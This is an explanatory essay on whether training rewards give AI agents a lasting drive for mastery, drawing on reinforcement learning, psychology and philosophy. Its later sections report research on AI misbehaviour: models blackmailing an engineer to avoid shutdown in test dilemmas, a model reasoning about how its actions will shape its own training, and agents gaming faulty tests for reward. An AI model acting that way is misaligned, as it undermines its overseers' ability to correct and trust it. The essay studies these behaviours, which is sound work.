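The simplest policy-gradient method records an attempt, works out its return $G$, and changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives to the action $a$ that the agent took in state $s$. The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes that action more likely. The baseline $b$ is usually an estimate of the return the agent normally gets.

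Suppose the robot arm can grip a latch from above or from below, and a single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of gripping from below at $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient for that grip is $1-p$. Suppose also that $p$ starts at 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and there is no baseline. If the arm grips from below and receives a return of 1, the weight rises by 0.4 and $p$ rises from 0.20 to 0.27. A return of 2 would raise $p$ to 0.36, and a return of 0 would leave it unchanged. With a baseline of 1, a return of 1 changes nothing, much as expected juice produces no error in the monkey.

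Reward appears in this rule only as a multiplier on the weight change. The arm's network receives a camera image and some joint angles but not the reward, which the critic issues after the attempt. The reward therefore affects how the arm moves only in later attempts.

This makes a competence reward less distinctive than its name suggests. The arm's critic issued a reward whenever the failure rate over the last hundred attempts dropped. Each new attempt replaces the oldest one in the record, so the rate drops only if the new attempt succeeds and the one it replaces was a failure. If the return covers a single attempt, the expected reward is the chance that the new attempt succeeds multiplied by the chance that the replaced attempt was a failure. The second factor averages 0.8 when the arm has been failing 80 times in a hundred and 0.02 when it has been failing twice. Because the arm cannot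 change the old attempt, this factor only scales the weight change, and the direction is the same as with a plain reward for opening the latch.

Training can credit a robot arm for practising well only if the return covers many attempts and the learning between them. A failed attempt that taught the arm something could then earn credit for later successes. In a common set-up, though, each attempt is a separate episode, and the return covers only that episode. A cellist's rewards have no such cut-off, because the same person practises today and enjoys playing better next month.

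### Whether the agent wants its reward

In 2022, AI safety researcher Alex Turner concluded from the policy-gradient rule that an agent trained this way will not automatically want reward. People usually quote this conclusion as "reward is not the optimization target". An agent that did want reward would reliably choose it over finishing the task if it could have only one. For example, it would press a button that issued the reward while the latch stayed shut.

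Reward acts as a multiplier, strengthening whatever processing led to the rewarded action. While the arm is opening a latch, its network is processing the latch and the grip, but not necessarily anything about reward. Turner argues that selecting agents for getting reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, in reply to the objection that such training should produce agents that want reward. If the arm earns reward only by opening latches, and every latch is red, then training favours getting reward, opening latches and reaching red objects equally.

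An agent that wants open latches might later become clever enough to understand the button. It could then foresee that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and leave it less interested in latches, so it would have a reason to refuse. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons.

Part of Turner's original argument no longer holds for language models. Turner had assumed that a network early in reinforcement learning has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but by that stage a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about reward. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

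Critics reply that wanting reward has an advantage wherever doing the task well does not earn the most reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward counts the tests its program passes, including a few tests that are themselves wrong. Training favours an agent that wants reward over one that wants correct programs, because only the first passes the wrong tests. In that model, though, wanting reward is only one of the motivations that would earn the highest score. An agent with some distant aim would score as well if it performed perfectly in order to be deployed, and so would an agent with a set of narrow habits that together covered every case. Developers also stop training well before behaviour is optimal, so an agent may end up with a motivation that scores a little worse.

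The online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* contains a different reply. One contributor imagines training a plain network, with no inputs, to choose between two levers, only the left of which gives a reward. The network learns to choose left, and if the levers swap after training stops, it keeps choosing left indefinitely. The contributor then imagines a network with memory that receives its own past rewards as an input and is trained while the levers swap from time to time. After training, when its weights no longer change, this network responds to a swap by choosing the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switching. The contributor concludes that a training method that includes no concept of pursuing reward has produced a network that pursues it.

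The example shows that policy-gradient training can make behaviour depend on reward as it arrives. It is less clear whether the network wants reward. A network that wanted to pull the working lever, and used past rewards as evidence of which one was working, would switch levers just as quickly. The two goals would lead to different behaviour if the network could set its own reward input to 1 without touching a lever, but the example doesn't include that option.

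Another contributor, who did research on dopamine, argues that people also pursue reward, but do it badly. People imagine outcomes and favour those they predict will be most rewarding. Most say they would refuse a machine that gave them a lifetime of simulated bliss, which the contributor explains by saying that they picture their abandoned families so vividly that this outweighs their other predictions. On this view, a more capable planner would make fewer such mistakes and pursue reward more strictly. The explanation is hard to test, since a person who simply cared about their family would also refuse. The contributor also takes "fun" to mean frequent, strong bursts of dopamine, an assumption needed to explain the cellist's love of improving by prediction errors.

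Neither side gives a reason to expect competence in particular to become the learned goal. If Turner is right, a competence reward strengthens whatever the network was processing when it received the reward, which would include its own skill only if it was tracking that skill. If the critics are right, the reward itself is the strongest alternative to competence as the learned goal.

### A reward system that stays on

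People's reward circuitry still responds to success in adulthood, even when success brings no other reward. In 2010, Kou Murayama and colleagues scanned Japanese participants' brains while they played an enjoyable game with a virtual stopwatch. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico report in *Beyond Reinforcement* that two parts of the brain's reward network, the anterior striatum and the midbrain, were more active after a success than after a failure, whether or not participants were paid for each success.

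A cellist's brain still evaluates and rewards her playing in her tenth year. Engineers, by contrast, often reduce a training bonus as an agent improves, and they generally stop computing rewards to train the network once they release it. Because the cellist's reward has never stopped, her case doesn't show that a love of mastery can outlast the reward that produced it. She may keep practising because each session still rewards her a little.

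A network's drive fades after the reward ends only if the network is still learning. The Q-learning agent's value for opening an empty box fell only because each attempt updated it. With the learning rate $\alpha$ at 0, the value would have stayed at 1 forever. If a released network has fixed weights, whatever drive it had at the end of training persists without further reward, and unrewarded attempts don't weaken it.

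In an intermediate case, developers remove the competence bonus but keep training the network on another task. The human evidence is little help here. Further training will weaken a drive to practise if practising interferes with the new task, but may leave the drive intact if it doesn't.

### Whether released models go on learning

At the end of 2026, developers still train language models in stages and release them as what *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* calls "mostly static artifacts". A chatbot that seems to remember its user is reading from a separate store of notes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a chatbot to the hero of *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

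One obstacle is that a network can lose old skills as it learns new material. Another is that every test applies to a particular set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, because the benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to the old version. It proposes a way for a model to update its weights without changing the file its developers shipped. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raises the same problem from the regulator's side. If a coding assistant keeps learning from its users, the system in use differs more and more from the one that was evaluated.

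Much of the work on updating therefore keeps training and use apart. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) studies further training on text newer than a model's original data. Most of the benefit came in the first third of a run, which suggests keeping updates short and running them at regular intervals. Other researchers want to merge training and use. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has started Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that continual learning through weight changes may be closer than most people assume.

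*Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out that an agent with a training cut-off acts only after release, whereas people learn and act at the same time. An agent that kept learning from a competence reward while it worked would be much more like the cellist. Its drive could fade, as hers could, but it could also grow in directions that nobody had tested.

### Local signals and learning without reward

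Gradient training calculates how a small change to each weight in the network would affect the probability of the action taken. Connections in the brain change without this calculation. On the usual account, each change depends only on the recent activity of the cells the connection joins and on a chemical signal that reaches a great many connections at once. That signal may also be incomplete. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* found that dopamine in one part of the striatum tracked an error based on what the current stimulus predicted, leaving out the rest of the animal's expectations.

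Gradient training is also noisy because it relies on a sample of attempts. If gripping from below is a poor technique that happened to work once, its probability still rises from 0.20 to 0.27. But each of the network's weights changes only to the extent that it affected the action, so the colour of the laboratory wall gains no influence over the arm unless the network was already using it. A less precise signal may attach value to more things, so that the cellist comes to love the smell of rosin and the room she practises in. If human reward works this way, judging from people's many incidental attachments would lead us to overestimate how many a network would form from the same reward.

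People also learn much without any reward. Dudhabhate and Costa describe experiments by Edward Tolman and others in which animals explored freely, showed no sign of learning, and later used what they had found. Language models similarly learn from text before they are trained with rewards. A person's love of mastery may come as much from learning without reward as from dopamine, so people are a less direct test of what reward does by itself.

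### A lifetime inside a context window

If a network's weights correspond to genes, as in the previous section's two-level comparison, a human lifetime corresponds to one context window, the stretch of text or experience that a model can take into account at once. In the lever example, long training gives the network with memory a way of learning, which it then uses to learn about each new pair of levers while its weights stay fixed. The network receives reward as an input, somewhat as a monkey tastes juice.

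The critic's number then takes the place of reproductive success, and the counterpart of dopamine would be activity inside the network that indicates, during a task, that things are going well. During a long task, an agent with such a mastery drive would detect signs that it was getting better at something and treat them as a reason to continue.

Training is unlikely to produce such a drive for skills that every task requires. The contributor who described the levers notes that when the same behaviour is right every time, building it in is more efficient than relearning it, and that evolution does this with instincts. A network would store those skills in its weights, so practising within a task would help only with what varied between tasks, such as an unfamiliar code base.

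How well the comparison fits depends on how much an agent learns while working. A robot arm that opens one latch per episode learns almost nothing within the episode, so individual human learning is the better comparison for its training. An agent that works for days and keeps notes is closer to an animal that learns over a lifetime. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) tested agents that adapted after release through their context, their weights or both, and suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use saved experience. In that arrangement, training shapes an agent that then learns through its context. But each new copy starts from the same weights, so a love of practice that arose only within one context would end with that context unless the agent's notes preserved it.

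### Bonuses that cancel out

An engineer who adds a bonus as a training aid would like a guarantee that it won't change what the agent should ultimately do. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that bonuses of one form come with such a guarantee. The engineer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

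$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let the arm's potential be 0 at rest, 4 when it touches the latch, 8 when the latch is half-turned, and 0 when the latch is open and the attempt is over. Opening the latch earns an outside reward of 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

| Step | Bonus | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|
| From rest to touching | 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6 | 3.60 |
| From touching to half-turned | 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2 | 2.88 |
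| From half-turned to open | 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8 | −6.48 |

The discounted bonuses add up to zero, so the arm's return is 8.1, the same as it would get from the outside reward alone. If the arm touches the latch, lets go and touches it again before opening it, the bonuses still add up to zero, because letting go carries a penalty of 4. The outside reward then arrives two steps later and is discounted to 6.56, so the extra touch lowers the arm's return.

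A careless bonus can have the opposite effect. Suppose the engineer gave 3.6 for every touch and subtracted nothing for letting go. Going straight to the open latch would earn 3.6 plus 8.1, or 11.7. Repeatedly touching the latch and letting go forever would earn about 18.9.

When a bonus is defined by differences in potential between states, the intermediate values cancel along any path, and the total depends only on where the arm started. The bonus therefore changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. Signed learning progress comes close to having this form if the state includes the arm's current skill and that skill serves as the potential. Absolute progress lacks this form because it rewards both losing a skill and regaining it. Human pleasure in improving doesn't seem to cancel either, since the cellist doesn't lose the enjoyment of an afternoon's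 practice when she stops playing.

The theorem concerns which behaviour earns the highest return, not why a trained network behaves as it does. Two networks could both open latches perfectly while only one had learned to like half-turned ones. Real training also stops before behaviour is optimal, and the bonus can affect what the network learns along the way. If a time limit ended an attempt with the latch half-turned, and the engineer did not subtract the remaining potential, the arm would keep a discounted bonus of 6.48. It could then learn to half-turn latches well before it first opened one, which is how such a bonus helps with hard tasks. Habits from that stage might persist in the finished network and appear where half-turning a latch serves no purpose.

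### When payment weakens interest

People's motives also respond to reward in a way that the policy-gradient rule does not predict. In 1970, Edward Deci asked what happens to someone's interest in an activity when an experimenter pays them for it and then stops. Most theories of the time treated interest and payment as additive motives, so payment should increase the activity and ending the payment should return it to its original level.

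For *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), Deci had 24 people work on Soma puzzles, in which one fits wooden pieces together to match a drawing, in three sessions on different days. Halfway through each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes. Participants could keep working on the puzzles, read magazines or do something else, while an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. In the second session, half of them earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, nobody was paid, and the group that had been paid spent less of the free period on the puzzles than in the first session. Their time also dropped relative to that of the group that was never paid. Psychologists now call this the undermining effect.

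The evidence was thin. Ryan and colleagues, who work in the tradition Deci founded, say that the difference was only marginally significant and that a leading journal would probably reject the paper today. Deci's second experiment had just eight participants, who wrote headlines for a student newspaper in two teams. One team earned 50 cents a headline for three weeks. It got little faster after the payments ended, while the unpaid team continued to speed up. In a third experiment, Deci used praise instead of money, and interest held steady.

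Other researchers found the effect with drawing and helping. In 1973 Mark Lepper and colleagues promised some schoolchildren a "good player" award for drawing, and days later those children chose to draw less than children who had received no award. Twenty-month-old toddlers who earned a toy for helping an adult later helped less often than toddlers who had received thanks or no response.

Researchers have disputed how general the effect is in several meta-analyses. Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in 1994 that it was minimal, and in 1996 Cameron and Eisenberger, the psychologist who proposed learned industriousness, suggested it was largely a myth. Deci and two colleagues responded in 1999 with *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, which covered 128 studies. Rewards for taking part in an activity reduced the time people later chose to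 spend on it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for completing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. A difference of 0.40 means that if one rewarded and one unrewarded person were picked at random, the unrewarded person would spend longer on the activity in about 61 per cent of pairs. Positive feedback increased the time people chose to spend by 0.33. Self-reported interest fell much less than time spent, by 0.15 with rewards for taking part and 0.17 with rewards for completion.

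Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, say that the 1994 analysis was seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect. Both camps were defending their own theories, so neither is impartial. The larger data set favours a real but modest effect, which depends heavily on the kind of reward.

Deci argued that people interpret rewards. Someone paid for each puzzle comes to see the money as the reason for doing it and feels less that they chose to do it, whereas people take praise mostly as a sign that they are competent. In Murayama's scanning experiment, participants who had been earning money for each success later played less in their free time, and their reward network was less active once the payments ended. This would fit Deci's account, but it would also fit a simple prediction error, in which the brain compares an unpaid success with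 the paid success it had learned to expect.

The policy-gradient rule has no equivalent of a person coming to see money as their reason for doing a task. Engineers who want both a task reward and a competence reward normally add them together, so removing the task reward leaves the competence reward unchanged. Deci set out to test this additive theory. Removing the task reward can still make an agent temporarily less likely to attempt the task. If a puzzle is worth 0.3 to an agent and payment adds 1, its baseline will settle near 1.3. The first unpaid puzzle then gives an error of −1, and training makes the agent less likely to attempt another, even though puzzles are still worth 0.3. This effect should end once the baseline has adjusted.

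*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discusses two effects that come closer to undermining. An agent that spends a long time in training doing only what earns reward may lose its other motives through disuse. An arm that had come to like practising might stop liking it after months of being rewarded only for opening latches. The result would resemble undermining, but it would be caused by further weight changes rather than by the arm's judgement about why it was acting.

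The other effect is the basis of inoculation prompting, in which developers change a model's training instructions to ask for behaviour the reward will favour anyway. If the reward favours a shortcut, the instructions permit it, and developers hope that training then strengthens instruction-following rather than a general tendency to take shortcuts. Here the model does receive a reason for acting as an input, as Deci's participants did, and the reason affects what it carries over to other situations. But payment weakened an interest people already had, whereas inoculation is meant to stop a new tendency from forming. Inoculation works through how developers describe the task, so adding a task reward to a competence reward would not by itself have the same effect. Developers could not count on the added reward to weaken an agent's liking for practice as payment weakened people's liking for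 puzzles.

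## Reflection and self-endorsement in human mastery

Deci's explanation of the undermining effect assumes that people have a view about why they are doing something. They also have views about whether they want the right things. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that this ability to evaluate their own desires separates persons from other animals. Many animals have desires, but a person can also have what philosophers call a second-order desire, such as wanting to have a certain desire or to be rid of one.

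Frankfurt focused mainly on what he called second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. People can also want a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. Self-endorsement is stronger than the doctor's curiosity, because it means approving on reflection of a desire one already has and wanting to keep it. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) describes how this begins. We notice what we are feeling, approve or disapprove of it, and want either to remain the sort of person we have observed or to be different. He thinks that watching ourselves in this way makes it harder to act spontaneously.

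Frankfurt calls a creature a wanton if it has desires but no preference about which of them it acts on. Harlow's monkeys may have been wantons with respect to their desire to work latches. By contrast, Frankfurt writes in a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page that an unwilling addict can meaningfully describe his craving as "a force other than his own".

### A player and a pianist

Imagine a man who plays an online game in which his character gains levels. Each new level makes him want the next, and he often plays until three in the morning. He has deleted the game twice and reinstalled it both times. He enjoys getting better at it, but would be glad to lose all interest in it.

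A pianist who has played for thirty years may have stopped enjoying practice some time ago and still do two hours every morning. If someone offered to make her stop caring how well she plays, she would refuse. She wishes she could enjoy practice again.

| | Feels the pull of practice | Stands by it | Would accept a painless way to stop caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive player | Yes | No | Yes |
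| Pianist | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Amateur cellist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Student cramming for a music exam | No | No | Yes, once the exam is over |

The player has a mastery drive but does not endorse it. The pianist has lost most of the drive but still wants to play well, and she endorses that desire. Either might practise for two hours tomorrow, so a record of their behaviour would not distinguish them. The difference would appear if they could change what they want.

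The pianist may also value a different kind of competence from the kind she used to enjoy. If her pleasure came from improving, it would have faded as her improvement slowed. She endorses playing well, and would probably stop practising if she could play well without it. So even when a drive and an endorsed value both concern "competence", they may be directed at different things.

The cellist is the hardest to interpret because she both enjoys playing and approves of it. Frankfurt discusses a similar case, a willing addict who is happy to be addicted but would take the drug even if he were unhappy about it. In T. M. Scanlon's summary of Frankfurt's view, it is only a coincidence that this addict acts on the desire he wants to act on. The cellist's approval might likewise make no difference to how much she plays. To find out, one would need to know what she would do if she stopped approving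 of it, or if she stopped enjoying it.

### From pressure to personal values

In psychology, self-determination theory describes how people come to endorse an activity they did not choose at first. It calls this process internalisation and divides it into stages. Suppose a pianist began at eight because her father would not let her watch television until she had practised. The theory calls this external regulation. By twelve she practised without being told, because she felt ashamed when she skipped a day. This is introjection, in which she has taken in the pressure without accepting the reason for it. At sixteen she decided that she wanted to play chamber music and that scales were worth it, which is identification. In adult life, being a musician fits with the other things she cares about, which is integration.

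People need not pass through the stages in this order. In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan treat internalisation as part of a natural tendency to bring one's motives into a unified self, a tendency that other people can support or obstruct. They distinguish intrinsic motivation, doing something because it is interesting, from well-internalised extrinsic motivation, doing it because it is important. A pianist who values playing well as an end has an intrinsic goal in the ordinary philosophical sense, but self-determination theory may still classify her motive as extrinsic because she doesn't practise for the enjoyment of practising.

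In a 1994 laboratory experiment, Deci, Haleh Eghrari and colleagues produced something like the difference between introjection and integration. They gave students a deliberately dull task, pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared on a screen, and varied three kinds of support: a reason for doing the task, an acknowledgment that it was boring, and language that emphasized choice rather than control. Students were then free to continue or stop. Those given at least two of the supports continued longer on average, and the ones who continued longest also tended to report finding the task useful and freely chosen. Among students given less support, longer persistence tended to go with lower ratings of both, so some kept pressing the key while feeling that they had little choice.

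The experiment lasted one session. The best-known study of persistence over a longer period, published by Luc Pelletier and colleagues in 2001, followed 369 competitive swimmers for 22 months. The swimmers first answered a questionnaire about why they swam, and the researchers checked who was still competing after 10 and 22 months. Swimmers who enjoyed the sport or had identified with its value were more likely to have stayed at both points. Introjected motives, such as guilt at the thought of missing training, predicted staying at 10 months but not at 22. External pressure made no clear difference at 10 months but predicted leaving by 22 months.

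The theory predicts this pattern, and the change in the effect of guilt is hard to explain just by keener swimmers staying longer. But the swimmers' motives were not randomly assigned, and a swimmer who was improving quickly had more reason both to value the sport and to continue. Two years is also short compared with a pianist's career.

The study is less helpful for separating endorsement from enjoyment, since both predicted staying and swimmers often have both. Burton, Lydon and colleagues found a clearer separation among students in 2006. Identifying with the value of schoolwork predicted better academic performance, whereas being interested in it predicted greater well-being whatever the student's marks. The well-being of students who identified most strongly depended more on how well they did. That fits the pianist, who would be miserable after a bad concert but would still practise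 the next day.

### How much the drive explains

The mastery drive explains short stretches of behaviour fairly well. People can spend twenty minutes on a puzzle without approving of their own curiosity, and the four-year-olds who favoured games they were learning from had probably not reflected on that preference. Deci and Ryan make a similar point about a man who plays a keyboard in the evening and loses himself in the music. He wouldn't enjoy it if he were forced to play or couldn't manage the piece, but he doesn't play in order to feel competent, and neither do children.

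The drive explains less about practice that continues for years. When K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues questioned violinists at a Berlin music academy in 1993, the students rated practising alone as the most important activity for improving. They also rated it as hard work and no more enjoyable than their other activities on average. The best of them had practised alone for about 7,400 hours by the age of 18. If the drive had made practice delightful, the students would have rated it as more enjoyable. They may have enjoyed having improved, as the participants in the experiments on rewarding effort seemed to enjoy a hard problem only once it was over. They may also have wanted careers. But an endorsed wish to be a good violinist would help to explain why someone with a weak or irregular pull towards practice accumulates thousands of hours.

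Deci and Ryan also contrast psychological needs with hunger. A hungry person thinks about food more and more, but someone who is repeatedly made to feel incompetent may aim lower and find a substitute, often without noticing. If that is right, a mastery drive alone should often weaken after repeated failure, and people who persist through a bad year need something else to keep them going. That could be their own approval of the pursuit, a contract, or a demanding teacher.

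No study has measured how much of lifelong mastery is due to the drive and how much to the person's endorsement of it, and the two probably strengthen each other. But endorsement is likely to matter most in the most impressive human examples used in the inference, people who perfect a skill for decades. They are therefore a doubtful precedent for what a competence reward would do to an agent that has no views about its own desires. The compulsive player is a closer precedent, and a worrying one, because a drive can take up most of a person's evenings even if the person doesn't endorse it.

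### Whether endorsement is just more learning

A sceptic could reply that the pianist's endorsement has the same origin as her other motives. Her parents praised diligence and her teachers admired commitment. Her brain's reward system responded to the praise, and in time she learned to approve of her own dedication. On this view, the pianist has two learned motives while the player has one, and calling one of the pianist's motives reflective adds nothing.

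Philosophers have a related worry that Frankfurt's theory leads to a regress. If endorsing a desire makes it truly mine, something has to make the endorsement mine, and a third-order desire only moves the problem up a level. Frankfurt changed his answer more than once, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. He first appealed to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to satisfaction, meaning that the person feels no restlessness about the motive or resistance to it. Satisfaction ends the regress because it is the absence of a further attitude, so nothing has to endorse it.

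Philosophers disagree about whether the origin of an endorsement matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes four kinds of account of when people govern themselves. On the first, which includes Frankfurt's, a motive only has to agree with the person's own point of view, however they came to hold that view. The second requires that the person could recognise good reasons against the motive, and the third that they could revise it by reasoning. A pianist whose conservatory had trained her never to question music would fail both tests. On the fourth, no motive is fully ours if events outside our control determined it, whether those events were brainwashing or an ordinary education.

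Predicting what an agent will do mostly doesn't require knowing where its endorsement came from. Even if the pianist's endorsement came entirely from praise, the pianist would still refuse the offer to stop caring, and the player would still accept it. A desire's origin can also matter little to the person who has it, as one commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* describes. The commenter's fear of death may have evolved because it helped spread genes, but learning this does not make death acceptable to them, and would not even if they had a million descendants. Evidence that dying would advance goals they hold dear could persuade them to accept it.

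The sceptic is right that if people learn to endorse their desires, a machine might too. But the compulsive player's case suggests that this endorsement has to be learned from something other than the reward that built the drive. The game has rewarded him for years, and he has come to approve of playing less as his urge to play has grown. His disapproval may well come from other rewards, such as his family's good opinion. A competence reward alone gives no reason to expect the agent to approve of the drive it creates.

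### Calculating instead of being curious

Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that being curious, enjoying curiosity and approving of that enjoyment each need their own mental machinery. Our approval even extends to other animals, as when we feel fond of a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container. Estimating the value of information, which they propose as an alternative to curiosity, needs none of this machinery.

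The textbook calculation compares how well an agent expects to do after finding something out with how well it expects to do without finding out:

$$\text{VoI} = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a U(a \mid o) \;-\; \max_a U(a)$$

Here $o$ ranges over the possible findings, $P(o)$ is the probability of each, and $U(a \mid o)$ is how much the agent expects to achieve by taking action $a$ after finding $o$. $U(a)$ is how much it expects to achieve by taking $a$ without the finding.

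Suppose the robot arm has 100 latches left to open, and its usual grip works 70 per cent of the time. A new grip has a one-in-four chance of working 90 per cent of the time once practised, and otherwise works 40 per cent of the time. Without practising, the arm should keep its usual grip, which would open 70 latches on average. If it practises enough to learn how well the new grip works, it can then use the better of the two, and the average rises to 75 (a one-in-four chance of 90 and a three-in-four chance of 70). If practising takes as long as opening two latches, the expected gain of five makes it worthwhile. With only ten latches left, the expected gain is half a latch, so the arm should not practise. An agent that enjoyed practice would enjoy it equally in both cases.

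Yudkowsky and Soares then ask whether a mind that calculates in this way would choose to add a feeling of curiosity. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with small titanium cubes. Someone tells it that it could redesign itself to feel happiness, and that afterwards it would never want to go back. The AI can agree and still decline, because a happy version of itself would spend some resources on being happy and make fewer cubes. For the same kind of reason, a person would refuse a pill that made them obsessed with cubes, even though they would later be grateful for it. And if the AI did care about feeling good, it would have no reason to make the feeling depend on discovery when it could feel good all the time.

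Yudkowsky and Soares argue against keeping a curiosity drive on the grounds that drives waste effort. Human curiosity evolved long before science, so many people enjoy the story of Thor throwing lightning bolts and are bored by the mathematics that explains lightning. Curiosity also leads people to play useless puzzle games. Any agent has limited resources and can get more of what it wants by using them efficiently. Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to boredom. An agent that wanted to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake would try many recipes, for as long as the expected improvement justified it, and then eat the best one forever without minding the repetition.

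They concede that none of this is certain. They allow that language models may mix instrumental strategies into their final values. They also say that an AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about finding things out, though these would very likely differ from human curiosity. This second concession covers a designer who adds a competence reward, so the remaining dispute is about what an agent with such a drive would do once it could examine and change itself.

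### An agent that values learning already

The argument about titanium cubes also works in the other direction. Suppose an agent values learning as an end, and someone offers to replace that value with an efficient calculation of what is worth learning. The agent can foresee that its successor would stop learning whenever the calculation showed that it wasn't worthwhile. That would be a loss by the agent's present values, so it would refuse for the same reason the cube-maker refused happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this when they say that the pressure towards efficiency applies to agents that do not "otherwise prefer doing it in an emotional way".

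Their two conclusions therefore differ in strength. An agent without a curiosity drive has little reason to adopt one as an end, since good enough calculation should serve its goals at least as well. The conclusion that an agent would discard a drive it already has follows only if the agent does not value the drive. The compulsive player, unlike the pianist, would trade the drive for calculation. Likewise, knowing that training produced a competence drive does not tell us whether the agent would keep it.

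The commenter who expects curiosity drives by default also objected that an agent must become capable before it can plan its exploration. A beginner lacks the good world model needed to estimate the value of information well. If a drive is the practical way to get through the early stages, developers will use one, and any desires it creates will already be in place when the agent becomes able to reflect.

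It is unclear how necessary such drives are. A reply to the same post points out that reinforcement-learning agents often do surprisingly well when their only exploration is an occasional random action. They can also learn from enormous records of human behaviour, including people's mistakes. The reply adds that an agent which has learned to gather exactly as much information as it needs may look curious without valuing information for its own sake.

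*Merits of Curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, used simulations to compare agents that sought one of six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise and information gain. Which reward worked best depended heavily on the type of environment and on whether the researchers scored agents on finding new states, model accuracy or visiting every state equally. Agents seeking a mixture of novelty and information gain did well on the first two measures across environments. These results give designers good practical reasons to use intrinsic rewards, but they do not show that an agent needs one. The study also did not test whether an agent would keep its desire for such a reward afterwards.

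If an early drive becomes wasteful but survives further training, the agent's attitude to it matters once the agent has some control over its own development. Yudkowsky and Soares think it unlikely that an AI would share the human fondness for curiosity, because that fondness depends on so many particular features of human brains and on cultures that praise it. Language models complicate this a little, since people have written a great deal in praise of learning and craftsmanship. A model could conceivably pick up the approval from that text without the drive, which would make it more like the pianist than the player.

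### Signs of something similar in language models

Researchers have not tested whether any model endorses its desires in Frankfurt's sense, but two reports from 2026 describe processes that resemble parts of such endorsement. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Anthropic's Claude models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant in a similar situation did nothing wrong. This reduced the average rate of bad behaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its conduct by appeal to ethics and its own values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

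More surprisingly, the training examples did not have to put the model itself in the dilemma. In another dataset, a user faced an ethical problem and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. Most of the benefit came from a final step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left that step out, the rate was 19 per cent.

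They also trained models on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs, many of which narrated the character's inner reasoning. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate test on a smaller model, the improvements from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

A model trained on good behaviour accompanied by reasons may not have internalised those reasons as a person would. Learning from examples alone is a little like doing as one is told, and behaviour that comes with reasons carries over better to new situations, as it seems to in people. But the reasons in the transcripts were explanations written for the user, and the model may have learned to produce the conduct and the explanation together without the explanation causing the conduct. Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model may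 give different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what it thinks itself, a gap that was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. They take it as a sign that the model has not fully identified with the character. The gap might be compared to introjection in people, although nobody has reported that the model feels anything like guilt.

All of this training concerned ethical conduct and character. The experiments did not measure whether a model seeks out practice or would mind losing a skill. The same method might make a model argue for the value of mastery if developers gave it enough documents on the subject, but the study did not test this.

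The second report comes closer to Frankfurt's idea of wanting to remain a certain sort of person. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) discusses safety-testing transcripts of GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Occasionally, the model considered that its answers might become training data. It reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later, or asked what kind of agent it wanted to be in future, and this influenced what it did. The researchers had not tried to elicit such reasoning, and the test scenarios did not mention training. In *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (2026), LessWrong writer N8 Programs quotes the model's remark that resisting shutdown is a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced".

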